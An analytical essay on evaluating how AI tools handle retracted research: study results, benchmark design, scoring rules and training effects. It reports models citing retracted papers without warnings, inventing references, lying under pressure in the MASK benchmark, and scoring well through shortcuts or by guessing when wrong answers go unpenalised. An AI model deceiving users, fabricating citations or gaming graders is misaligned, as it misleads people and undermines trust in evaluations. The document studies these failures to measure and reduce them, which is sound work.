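Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee who also worked on the stem-cell study, ran an earlier test using 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The error is referring to a retracted paper without a warning, so ChatGPT made it about twice in 21 questions. This low count may overstate how well ChatGPT handles retractions, because a model also avoids the error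 when it never finds the paper.

In June 2025 the magazine put questions based on the same 21 papers to four tools that search the scientific literature. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

| Tool | Retracted papers cited without a warning, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Consensus | 18 |

Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers. The magazine attributes this large change over two months to the new data and doesn't mention a better language model. A search tool's score therefore reflects its database as much as its model.

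The widest comparison is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, who are doctors at the Medical University of Graz. Between June and September 2025, they tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked everything twice.

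| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in an overview without a warning (of 15) | Questions where the mark changed on repeating (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
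| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three are tools made for research, and they did not handle a single paper correctly from start to finish. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own stored databases, which do not keep up with retractions. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a check at a New York cancer centre that fits this explanation. A librarian asked SciSpace whether a journal had retracted a certain article, and the tool replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." It had used only an old copy of the article.

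The first column is a strict measure, because a tool fails a paper if it gets any of the five questions wrong. ChatGPT 5's eight papers account for 40 correct answers. The other seven could add 0 to 28 more, so its accuracy on individual questions could be anywhere from 53% to 91%. It is even harder to tell from a score of zero where a tool went wrong, so the results for each question are much more useful to someone who wants to fix the tool.

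Replies that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" were also marked wrong if they didn't mention the retraction. That is fair when the question is whether the journal has retracted the paper. In an overview, though, calling the paper controversial is still better than recommending it, and a grader who can only mark replies right or wrong can't show that difference.

The marking was lenient in other respects. A tool passed the overview questions if it failed to find the paper. The researchers later added a group of sound papers to see how often the tools could find a given article. Newer versions of the tools did so up to 90% of the time. The questions about retraction included no sound papers, so a tool that answered "yes" every time would have got those right. The fifth question, "Why is [the paper] retracted?", even gives the answer to the fourth.

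In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted one of the 15 papers, the 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet and heart disease, and republished it with a corrected analysis. A tool's recommendation of the trial may well refer to the republished version, which doctors can still cite. The evaluator should either give each paper like this its own entry in the answer key or leave it out.

Reports of these studies also need checking against the originals. Labenbacher and colleagues describe Gu's imaging study as finding unacknowledged retracted papers in more than 70% of prompts. This conflicts with MIT Technology Review's account that ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five of 21 cases (24%) and warned about some of them.

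### Newer models

The models in all these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. The evidence from late 2026 is anecdotal. McIntosh and Agrawal got ChatGPT to recommend Brian Wansink's retracted soy study in October 2026. They also asked it for a trustworthy article on how a molecule called TIGIT regulates the immune response, and it offered a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

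Both questions asked for trustworthy work, so naming the paper amounted to endorsing it, which was a clear error. The two examples show that the problem still occurs but not how often, especially since the people who chose them were looking for failures. An evaluator who needs a rate for a current model has to run a new test.

### Designing a new test

The grader should separately score whether each reply names the retracted paper and whether it warns about the retraction. What counts as an error depends on the question. If the question is "Which study concluded this?", a reply that leaves the paper out fails to answer, and one that names it without a warning makes a lesser error. If the question is "What is the best evidence on this?", leaving the paper out is fine. The grader should also score invented references separately, because a model that produces them, like DeepSeek-V3, would otherwise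 look cautious for not naming the retracted paper.

The test also needs the same questions about sound papers. Otherwise, a model can use a shortcut to score well without knowing about retractions.

| Question | Shortcut that works if every paper is retracted |
|---|---|
| How good is this paper? | Criticise every paper |
| Is this claim true? | Doubt every claim |
| Has this paper been retracted? | Always say yes |
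| Which of these references have been retracted? | Flag everything by a notorious author |
| What has been published on this topic? | Find very few papers |

Some models do behave like this. When Thelwall prompted his three models to check the MDPI papers for "clear errors" of method, Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the papers in every journal, and GPT-OSS-120B in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. If the test set contained only retracted papers, Gemma 3 would look excellent at detecting bad research.

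The sound papers should resemble the retracted ones as closely as possible in field, age and fame. Metze's list does this best, since it includes papers by the same author. A mix of ordinary papers and controversial ones that have survived criticism would be better still, with a separate false-alarm rate reported for each group.

For each item, the evaluator should record the dates needed to compare the notice with the model's effective cutoff. They should also log the date of each answer and check on that day that the sound papers are still sound. Search tools can change during a study. Labenbacher and colleagues collected their data over about four months, and Consensus improved its retraction data during the same summer, so their results for Consensus may combine two versions of the tool.

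The evaluator should ask each question several times because the replies vary. GPT-4o mini called 12 of Thelwall and colleagues' 61 claims true in all ten replies, but called 38 of them true at least once. Asking each question once could have given any count from 12 to 38. The report should state whether it uses the average failure rate or the share of claims on which the model ever fails. The average reflects what a user who asks once can expect, but the share that ever fail matters more when a single bad answer could do harm.

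Repeating questions is no substitute for testing more papers, because replies about the same claim tend to be alike. With ten replies per claim, 610 replies carry much less information than replies about 610 separate claims would. Gracia put 59 questions to five models about passages of European Union law that had contained an official error. Of the answers that gave either the erroneous or the corrected version, 45% gave the erroneous one. The 95% confidence interval is 36% to 54% if every answer counts as independent, but 31% to 60% if the calculation allows for similarity between answers to the same question. The Graz study used only 15 papers, so ChatGPT 5's 53% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

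Finally, the evaluator should ask some of the questions twice, once without the retraction notice and once with it in the prompt. This separates a model that doesn't know about the retraction from one that knows and ignores it. Gracia ran an equivalent test on the legal texts, showing the models the original and corrected passages side by side and asking which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When both passages were dated and the correction was labeled, the four larger models chose the corrected passage at least 99% of the time, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it only 65% of the time.

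Gracia also showed each pair in both orders. Without labels, the four larger models picked whichever passage came second between 82% and 95% of the time, so if the corrected passage had always come second, their high scores would have looked like knowledge of the law.

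## Choosing a scoring rule

Two evaluators can grade the same answers and rank the models in opposite orders if they disagree about what counts as correct once a journal has retracted the source. An evaluator can keep the original answer key, or use current-truth scoring, which grades an answer against what is known on the day of grading, or cutoff-relative scoring, which grades it against what was publicly known at the model's cutoff. An evaluator can also drop the affected questions, or give two scores, one for whether the claim is correct today and one for whether the answer represented its evidence and date properly.

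### The same replies under three rules

Suppose three models with the same training cutoff answer 100 questions from memory. The answer key is still right for 60 of these, the stable questions. The other 40 are about research findings from papers that journals have since retracted, 20 well before the cutoff and 20 after it. No other good evidence supports these findings, so each is now refuted or unsupported.

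Model A answers 57 stable questions correctly and states all 40 withdrawn claims as fact. Model B answers 54 stable questions correctly and reports the 20 early retractions. It repeats the 20 findings that journals retracted later, but dates each one, as in "As of January 2026, one trial had found that the drug shortens colds." Model C also answers 54 stable questions correctly and abstains on all 40 withdrawn claims. The models' remaining answers to stable questions are wrong.

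| Rule | A: correct | B: correct | C: correct | A: one point off per wrong answer | B: one point off | C: one point off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 97 | 74 | 54 | 94 | 48 | 48 |
| Current truth | 57 | 74 | 54 | 14 | 48 | 48 |
| Cutoff-relative | 77 | 94 | 54 | 54 | 88 | 48 |

The original key still lists the 40 findings as correct, so A gets a point for each, while B gets points only for the 20 it repeated. Under current-truth scoring, A gets no points for the 40 findings and B gets points for the 20 retractions it reported, which puts B ahead. B's total is 74 under both rules, but 20 of those points come from different questions.

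Cutoff-relative scoring gives A and B 20 more points each than current-truth scoring, because the findings that journals later retracted still had support at the cutoff. C's total is the same under every rule because an abstention receives no points.

### Keeping the original key

Keeping the answer key unchanged lets researchers compare new scores with old ones. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version of *WorkBench*, a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, and 57% on the corrected one. Someone who compared a 2024 score with a 2026 score could easily mistake that difference for progress. The corrections changed the wording or the right answer of only 56 tasks (8%), and changes to the grading brought the share of tasks affected to about 14%.

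But under the original key, A gains a point for each retracted finding it repeats, and B loses 20 points for correctly reporting retractions. Ordinary outdated answers cause the same problem, and old keys remain in use. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, two of the benchmarks Jiang and colleagues audited, each received more than 1,000 citations in 2024.

Rerunning an old model on the corrected key, as *WorkBench Revisited* did with GPT-4, allows comparison with newer models without the original key's errors. The original key is then needed only to reproduce a published score or to compare against an old model that nobody can run any more.

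### Marking against what is known today

The case for current-truth scoring is that users need answers that are correct today. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know that the evidence for it has been discredited, whether that happened before or after the model's cutoff.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) test models without search on 6,000 expert-level questions and estimate when each answer first became public. They consider it reasonable for models with earlier cutoffs to lose points, because this rewards recent knowledge. The choice has little effect on their scores, as fewer than 2% of the questions became answerable only in 2025.

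Their argument works better for new facts than for retractions. A model can abstain on a new fact it has never come across, but it has no particular reason to abstain when its training data contains a well-regarded study and no sign of trouble with it. If a journal retracts that study a month after the cutoff, the model loses a point for an answer that a careful expert would also have given at the cutoff.

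Current-truth scores also fall over time. At the cutoff, before journals retracted the last 20 papers, A would have had 77 correct answers and B 94. The same answers now score 57 and 74. Comparing an old model with a new one therefore partly measures the difference in their ages. That is fine for someone choosing a product, because an old product is worse in this respect, but not for a researcher testing whether a new training method works better.

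Before marking anything, the evaluator also has to decide how to score a dated answer. "As of January 2026, one trial had found that the drug shortens colds" is still literally true after the retraction. The table lists it as wrong today because the user asked about the drug and would probably conclude that it works. B would have 94 correct answers under current-truth scoring if such answers counted as right. With one point off per wrong answer, B scores 48 if they count as wrong, 68 if they count as neither right nor wrong, and 88 if they count as right.

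### Marking against what the model could have known

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives a principled reason for considering the cutoff. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators may use everything known now to judge whether a statement is likely to be false, but only the information available when the system made the statement to judge whether it was negligent.

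By this standard, all 40 of A's claims about withdrawn findings are bad answers, but only the 20 with early retractions could be negligent. Current-truth scoring counts the bad answers, and cutoff-relative scoring comes closer to counting the negligent ones.

A training cutoff does not excuse every error, though. Evans and colleagues hold a system responsible for any information it could easily access, so a model with a search engine is responsible for a retraction notice that a simple search would find, even one published after its cutoff. They would also hold developers responsible for information that they should reasonably have supplied. A company that sells a literature-search tool without connecting it to a retraction database could hardly use the model's cutoff as an excuse.

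The standard also should not depend on how weak the system being graded is, because companies could then escape blame by deploying systems that seem incapable of doing better. Evans and colleagues suggest comparing a statement with what other AI systems say in a similar situation. For retractions, that comparison may be too forgiving. The three open models that Thelwall tested missed most of the retracted papers, so a model that did equally badly would look normal. Evans and colleagues anticipate that all the systems in a field may make the same false statements, and suggest that evaluators could then build their own system for comparison. For a model with search, that system could be a simple program that looks up each cited paper in a retraction database.

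Cutoff-relative scoring also gives developers an incentive to state an earlier cutoff, because doing so can improve their score. Suppose an earlier date moves 10 of the 20 early retractions to after the cutoff. A's count rises from 77 to 87, though its answers haven't changed. B stays at 94, provided the grader accepts a correct report of a retraction regardless of when the notice appeared. Evaluators should therefore measure the cutoff themselves, as Pęzik and colleagues did.

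The rule also requires a different answer key for each cutoff, and its scores don't measure how many answers are right today. A and B each get 20 points for the findings that journals later retracted, although only B's answers include a date that a reader can check.

### Dropping the affected questions

An evaluator who drops all 40 questions avoids these arguments. On the 60 that remain, A gets 95% right and B and C each get 90%. Dropping questions is a reasonable way to measure general knowledge, as long as the evaluator reports how many they dropped and why.

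Dropping every question with a retraction is a poor way to choose a model for research, because it removes A's worst errors and every difference between B and C. Dropping only the 20 questions with later retractions is better, because all three models had a fair chance on the remaining 80. A answered 57 of those correctly, B 74 and C 54. With one point off per wrong answer, the scores are 34, 68 and 48.

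### Taking points off for wrong answers

When only correct answers earn points, a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that four of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining. On a question with four choices, a random guess scores a quarter of a point on average. Ravikumar proposes recording three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained) and publishing the abstention rate next to accuracy.

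This matters even more when the key contains mistakes. A model that declines to answer a mislabelled question scores worse than one that repeats the labeller's mistake, because the mistake matches the key and earns the point. Ravikumar incorrectly says that the two models score the same.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty *k* for each wrong answer:

score = correct − *k* × wrong

The right half of the first table uses *k* = 1. Under the original key, A loses only three points, for its three wrong answers to stable questions. B gains 20 points for repeating the findings that journals retracted later and loses 20 for reporting the early retractions, which contradicts the key. That leaves its score on the stable questions, 54 − 6 = 48. C also has 48, because it said nothing about the withdrawn findings.

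Under current-truth scoring, B and C tie again, but this time B gains 20 points for the early retractions and loses 20 for the later ones. A drops from second place to last because its 43 wrong answers reduce its score from 57 points to 14.

Under cutoff-relative scoring, B loses only six points, all on the stable questions, and finishes far ahead with 88. A gains 20 points on the findings that journals retracted later and loses 20 on the ones retracted early. Its total is therefore the 54 points it earned on the stable questions (57 − 3), which is the only reason it beats C by six.

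The ties disappear at any other penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the general formula. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, the penalty should be

*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A one-point penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a three-point penalty to 75%. With the three-point penalty, B scores −4 under both the original key and current truth, while C scores 36. Under cutoff-relative scoring, C overtakes A once the penalty exceeds 23/17 points (about 1.35), a threshold of 57.5%. An evaluator should therefore base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer would do, and set it before seeing the results.

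Jackson and colleagues use *k* = 1 for their main score:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

"All questions" here includes partly correct answers and abstentions, which earn nothing. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which the paper notes would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. The paper therefore also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. Graded by current truth, that rate is 100% for A and B, which never abstain, and 13% for C (6 of 46). The rate does not distinguish B, which reported 20 retractions, from A, which reported none.

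Frequent abstention doesn't prove that a model is weighing its chances, either. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. C's abstentions are better evidence because it answered all 60 stable questions. If a model also abstains on most stable questions, the wording of the prompt is a more likely explanation than doubt about the retracted papers.

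A fixed penalty also treats an unsupported claim as just as bad as a refuted one. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy between 0 and 1 and measuring its severity as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a higher *a* puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. Suppose a refuted claim has an accuracy of 0 and an unsupported one has 0.5. Two unsupported claims then count as much as one refuted claim when *a* = 1, and four do when *a* = 2. The accuracy values are a matter of judgement, so this refinement is worth the trouble mainly where refuted claims could do serious harm.

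### Giving two scores

A single score can't show both whether a claim is right and whether the model presented its evidence fairly, so an evaluator can report two scores. The claim score is the current-truth score. The evidence score is the share of answers that meet two conditions. The answer must not present a paper as sound if the model could have known it was retracted, and if the answer depends on research that may since have changed, it must give a true date or name the source.

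B passes on all 40 withdrawn findings. A fails on the 20 early retractions because it ignores the notices, and on the other 20 because it gives no date. C made no claims, so the evaluator should report 40 abstentions instead of a perfect score.

Hindsight can easily make this second score unfair. At the cutoff, no model could tell which 20 papers journals would later retract, so an evaluator can't fairly require dates for those 20 alone. The evaluator has to require them for every finding of the same kind, such as results that depend on one recent study, including those among the stable questions. B deserves its marks only if it also dates comparable findings that turned out to be sound.

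A model could also add "as of my training data" to every answer. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating, so developers have some reason to avoid them. The evaluator can discourage them more directly by counting unnecessary dates on questions whose answers never change, such as the year of a battle. A dated claim also has to be correct. "As of 2025, this study is considered reliable" is false if the journal retracted the study in 2019.

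A third measurement, honesty, can show whether a model left out something it knew. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. The belief is accurate if it matches the truth, and a statement is a lie if it contradicts the belief and is meant to convince someone. A model that has never learned of a retraction can therefore be wrong about the retracted paper and still be honest.

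In one test, a model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. The researchers then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes/no facts they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another model converts each reply into a definite value, and a program compares the values. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic result matched the human label 86.4% of the time.

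Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025 with listed rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are now old, and the prompts pressured them in a way that an ordinary question about a study doesn't. The results are a good reason to measure honesty separately from accuracy, but they don't show how often models conceal retractions.

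*MASK* also counts only false statements, not omissions. It would therefore miss the most likely form of concealment, where a model recommends a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. An evaluator can adapt the method by first asking for evidence and then, in a new conversation, asking several times whether the journal has retracted the paper. If the model consistently answers "yes" after recommending the paper without a warning, it had the information and left it out. If it consistently answers "no", the problem is accuracy.

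### Scoring the citations

When a system writes a research summary, the evaluator can score its citations as well as its claims. The retraction-aware citation score from *Dead Science Walking* is

*R*ₐ = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

A summary scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 if one of its eight supporting citations is to a retracted paper and it doesn't warn the reader. It would score 1 if it warned about the retraction or mentioned the paper only as history. The evaluator can compute the score from public retraction data, but someone still has to judge whether each citation supports a claim and whether the warning is clear.

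Retractions are rare, so a system that ignores them may still score about 0.998 on ordinary topics, according to the paper's estimate. That score corresponds to two unflagged retracted papers in every 1,000 citations and is almost the same as a perfect system's. The score is informative only on questions where retracted papers are common, such as those about contested treatments or fields with a lot of fraud.

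A more serious flaw is that a summary without any citations scores 1, because the formula replaces a zero denominator with 1 and gives 1 − 0/1 = 1. A system can also raise its score without correcting its errors. If the summary with eight citations added 12 sound ones, its score would rise from 0.875 to 0.95, but the summary would still cite the retracted paper without a warning.

Invented references cause the same problem, because no journal can retract a paper that doesn't exist. If each answer in Yao and colleagues' stem cell test counts as one supporting citation, DeepSeek-V3 scores highest at 0.99, even though it invented most of its references. ChatGPT scores 0.70 and Grok 3 scores 0.60. Evaluators who use this score should first exclude nonexistent references and summaries with no citations. They should report how many of each they excluded and how many retracted papers were cited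 without a warning.

### Checking the grader

These rules require a grader that can compare dates, which language models don't always do well. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which newer documents often replace. They showed models an answer that cited a replaced standard, then the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 citations that were correct on their date. It was flagging old documents without comparing the dates. A grader like that would mark B's dated answers wrong under any rule.

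Incomplete records can also mislead models. When Shah and colleagues gave four newer models the titles, dates and abstracts of both the outdated document and its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. They then added an official-looking record that lacked the entry for the replacement and so listed the outdated document as still in force. Gemini fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5 from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

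A warning that the record might be incomplete brought the first three back to 22, 23 and 17, but Gemma only to 5. It also led the first three to flag more documents that were still in force. Retraction databases have gaps too, so a grader that relies on one will probably approve some retracted papers. The evaluator can test for this by removing a few known retractions from the grader's list and counting how many the grader still catches.

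Shah and colleagues also had the models give a reason for each objection. Three of the four models objected to about two in five correct answers that cited the newer standard, but they never objected that the standard was out of date. A grader should likewise have to say that the paper is retracted, or that the date is wrong, before the evaluator counts an error of that kind.

### A reporting template

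A good report gives readers enough detail to apply a different scoring rule if they disagree with the evaluator's choice. The description of model B's test might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Version 3, last checked on 1 December 2026, four questions retired |
| Model | Exact version, tested on 3 December 2026 |
| Cutoff | Stated: March 2026. Measured on medical news: January 2026. Margin: nine months |
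| Source of answers | Memory, with search off |
| Date shown to the model | 3 December 2026 in every run |
| Instructions | May abstain; one point off for each wrong answer |
| Dated answers | Count as repeating the claim |
| Grader | Model and version, date of its retraction list, agreement with people on 200 replies |
| Repetitions | Ten per question, averaged |

The date shown to the model is easy to overlook because many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six models on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding, changing only this date. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, the answers to a median of 6.6% of the questions switched between correct and incorrect. The overall score typically moved by only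 about two points because most of the switches cancelled out.

None of the 11 evaluation tools the researchers examined fixes the date by default. The answers to their test questions didn't depend on the date, so a test of dated answers may well be more sensitive to it. Someone comparing individual replies from two days could then mistake the date's effect for a change in the model.

The results should show what the models did, before any rule turns the replies into points.

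| Model | Stable questions: right / wrong | Early retractions: asserted / reported / abstained | Later retractions: asserted without a date / dated / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 / 3 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| B | 54 / 6 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
| C | 54 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

A reader can use these counts to calculate every score in the first table, change the penalty, or give credit for dated answers. A real report would also need a column for retractions close to the cutoff and separate rows for refuted and unsupported claims.

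### Which rule to use

Cutoff-relative scoring with a penalty for wrong answers is the best choice for comparing models. If the models have different cutoffs, a newer model may win simply because it is newer. To prevent this, the main score should use only stable questions and papers that journals retracted well before the earliest cutoff, so that one answer key is fair to all the models. The remaining retractions can go on a separate line.

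A deployed product needs current-truth scoring because its users act on the answers today. The evaluator should test the product as customers receive it, including any search engine, and set the penalty according to how much harm a mistake could do. A medical assistant might lose three points or more for a wrong answer, while one point is probably enough for a quiz app. The evaluator should also report the evidence score next to the result, because it shows whether users get enough information to notice an outdated answer. Negligence matters when deciding what the developer should have done differently. Missing a notice from yesterday may be excusable even for a product with search, but missing one from nine years ago is not.

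For training, the developer should combine cutoff-relative scoring with the evidence score. The original key would reward a model for repeating retracted findings. Current-truth scoring would reward it for reporting retractions that are absent from its training data. The model might memorise those answers, but for other papers it could learn only to guess, perhaps from how controversial the authors are, and would then wrongly flag sound work. It can learn from its training data to give an answer dated to its cutoff, and a confidence threshold in the reward can teach it when to abstain.

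## What to train a model to say from memory

A model that answers without search can't look up a retraction notice. It may have learned of the retraction in training, or only of the paper, and developers should train it to answer differently in each case. If it remembers the retraction, it should report it and give the reason if it can. If it remembers only the paper and later research could change the answer, it should give its answer as of a stated date. It should abstain if it is unsure of the answer, and it should never invent a retraction.

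### Good and bad answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model with a cutoff of January 2026 whether a drug shortens colds. The only evidence was a 2022 trial, which the journal retracted because the researchers had invented data.

| Answer | If the journal retracted the trial in March 2023 | If the journal retracted the trial in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "There is no good evidence that it does. One trial found a benefit, but the journal retracted it in 2023 over invented data." | "One trial from 2022 found that it did. As of January 2026, I know of no other trial." |
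| Acceptable | "The journal retracted the only trial I know of. I don't remember why." | "I don't know." |
| Bad: repeats the finding | "Yes, it shortens colds by a day." | "Yes, it shortens colds by a day." |
| Bad: claims too much | "No. The retraction proves that the drug doesn't work." | "No. The journal has retracted the trial." |
| Bad: says nothing useful | "Science is always changing, so findings may be revised." | "Science is always changing, so findings may be revised." |

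The good answer about the 2023 retraction doesn't say that the drug fails, because a faked trial leaves the claim unsupported rather than disproved. Leaving out the reason for a retraction is better than guessing it, since the models Thelwall tested usually got the reason wrong even when they were right about the retraction. His prompt may have encouraged them to invent a retraction notice, because it asked them to copy out the notice where relevant and they had none to copy. A developer should not reward details that the model is unlikely to have learned.

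The claim of a retraction in the last column is true today, but the model could only have guessed it.

### How the answer key shapes the model

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text (pre-training), then shape how it answers (post-training). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

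Grading against an outdated answer key rewards the model for repeating retracted findings. If the model learned of both the paper and its retraction notice in pre-training, this reward trains it to ignore the notice, so it could give worse answers than it did before this training.

If an up-to-date answer key includes retractions from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model has to learn them as new facts in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it can earn the point only by guessing.

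### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects what it already knows. The researchers used short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, varying the examples in the prompt, to find out what it already knew. If none of the answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

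The researchers then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. As it learned the unknown ones, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of it, its accuracy on test questions drops by about four points (8.3 × 0.5).

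The damage was much greater when every fact in the training set was unknown. The model's accuracy on test questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning was 95.6% if the researchers stopped training at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early prevents most of the harm, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so it is little help to a developer who wants the model to learn about retractions.

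The researchers also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", in a set where half the questions were unknown.

| Fine-tuning examples | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to every question | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36% | 22% | 41% |

These are shares of all test questions, with training stopped at the best point. The model that abstains gets fewer questions right, but it scores higher overall if each wrong answer is penalized by more than about a fifth of a point. Longer training did it little harm, as its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%.

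Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They fine-tuned the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%.

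In the newer study, though, Kaplan and colleagues disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning a general habit of giving answers it had no knowledge to support, in which case any new facts should do similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts about things with either realistic names or random identifiers. The realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, but the random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. New facts therefore seem to interfere mainly with stored facts about similar things. For example, after a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

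Retractions could be hard to teach, because a retracted paper often resembles sound papers on the same topic by the same authors. Teaching a model that journals have retracted 50 of Joachim Boldt's papers might lead it to say that his other papers were retracted too. Neither study tested this, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on retractions should then check what it says about similar papers that are sound.

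Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage with a method called self-distillation. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on both known and unknown facts, with a penalty whenever its predicted probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. In a more realistic test with 15,000 general instructions, accuracy finished 1.7 points below its peak, compared with 7.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

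The 2024 result is therefore not a reason to avoid all new facts. A developer could use self-distillation to add recent retractions before releasing a model, and evaluators would have to use a later cutoff for those papers. But this training can't include retractions that happen after release, so the model also needs a good way to answer when a retraction is missing from its training data.

To teach a model only how to answer, a developer can update just its attention layers, which pass information between words. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the known facts. The same method could suit training a model when to give a date or abstain, though their task was simpler.

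### Making wrong answers cost something

A correct answer key isn't enough if the grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, because a model trained to score well under such grading is being trained to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for errors, who should write something even when unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

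The argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score for answering = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Without a penalty, this is just *p*, so even a wild guess is at least as good as abstaining. With a penalty, answering is better than abstaining only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Setting this equal to a chosen threshold *t* gives the formula that Moon uses, *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but that matches a threshold of two-thirds.)

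| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question's instructions so that the model can adjust to it. They support this with mathematics rather than a training experiment. The small models Moon tested hardly responded to a stated threshold, so developers would probably have to train models to adjust to one.

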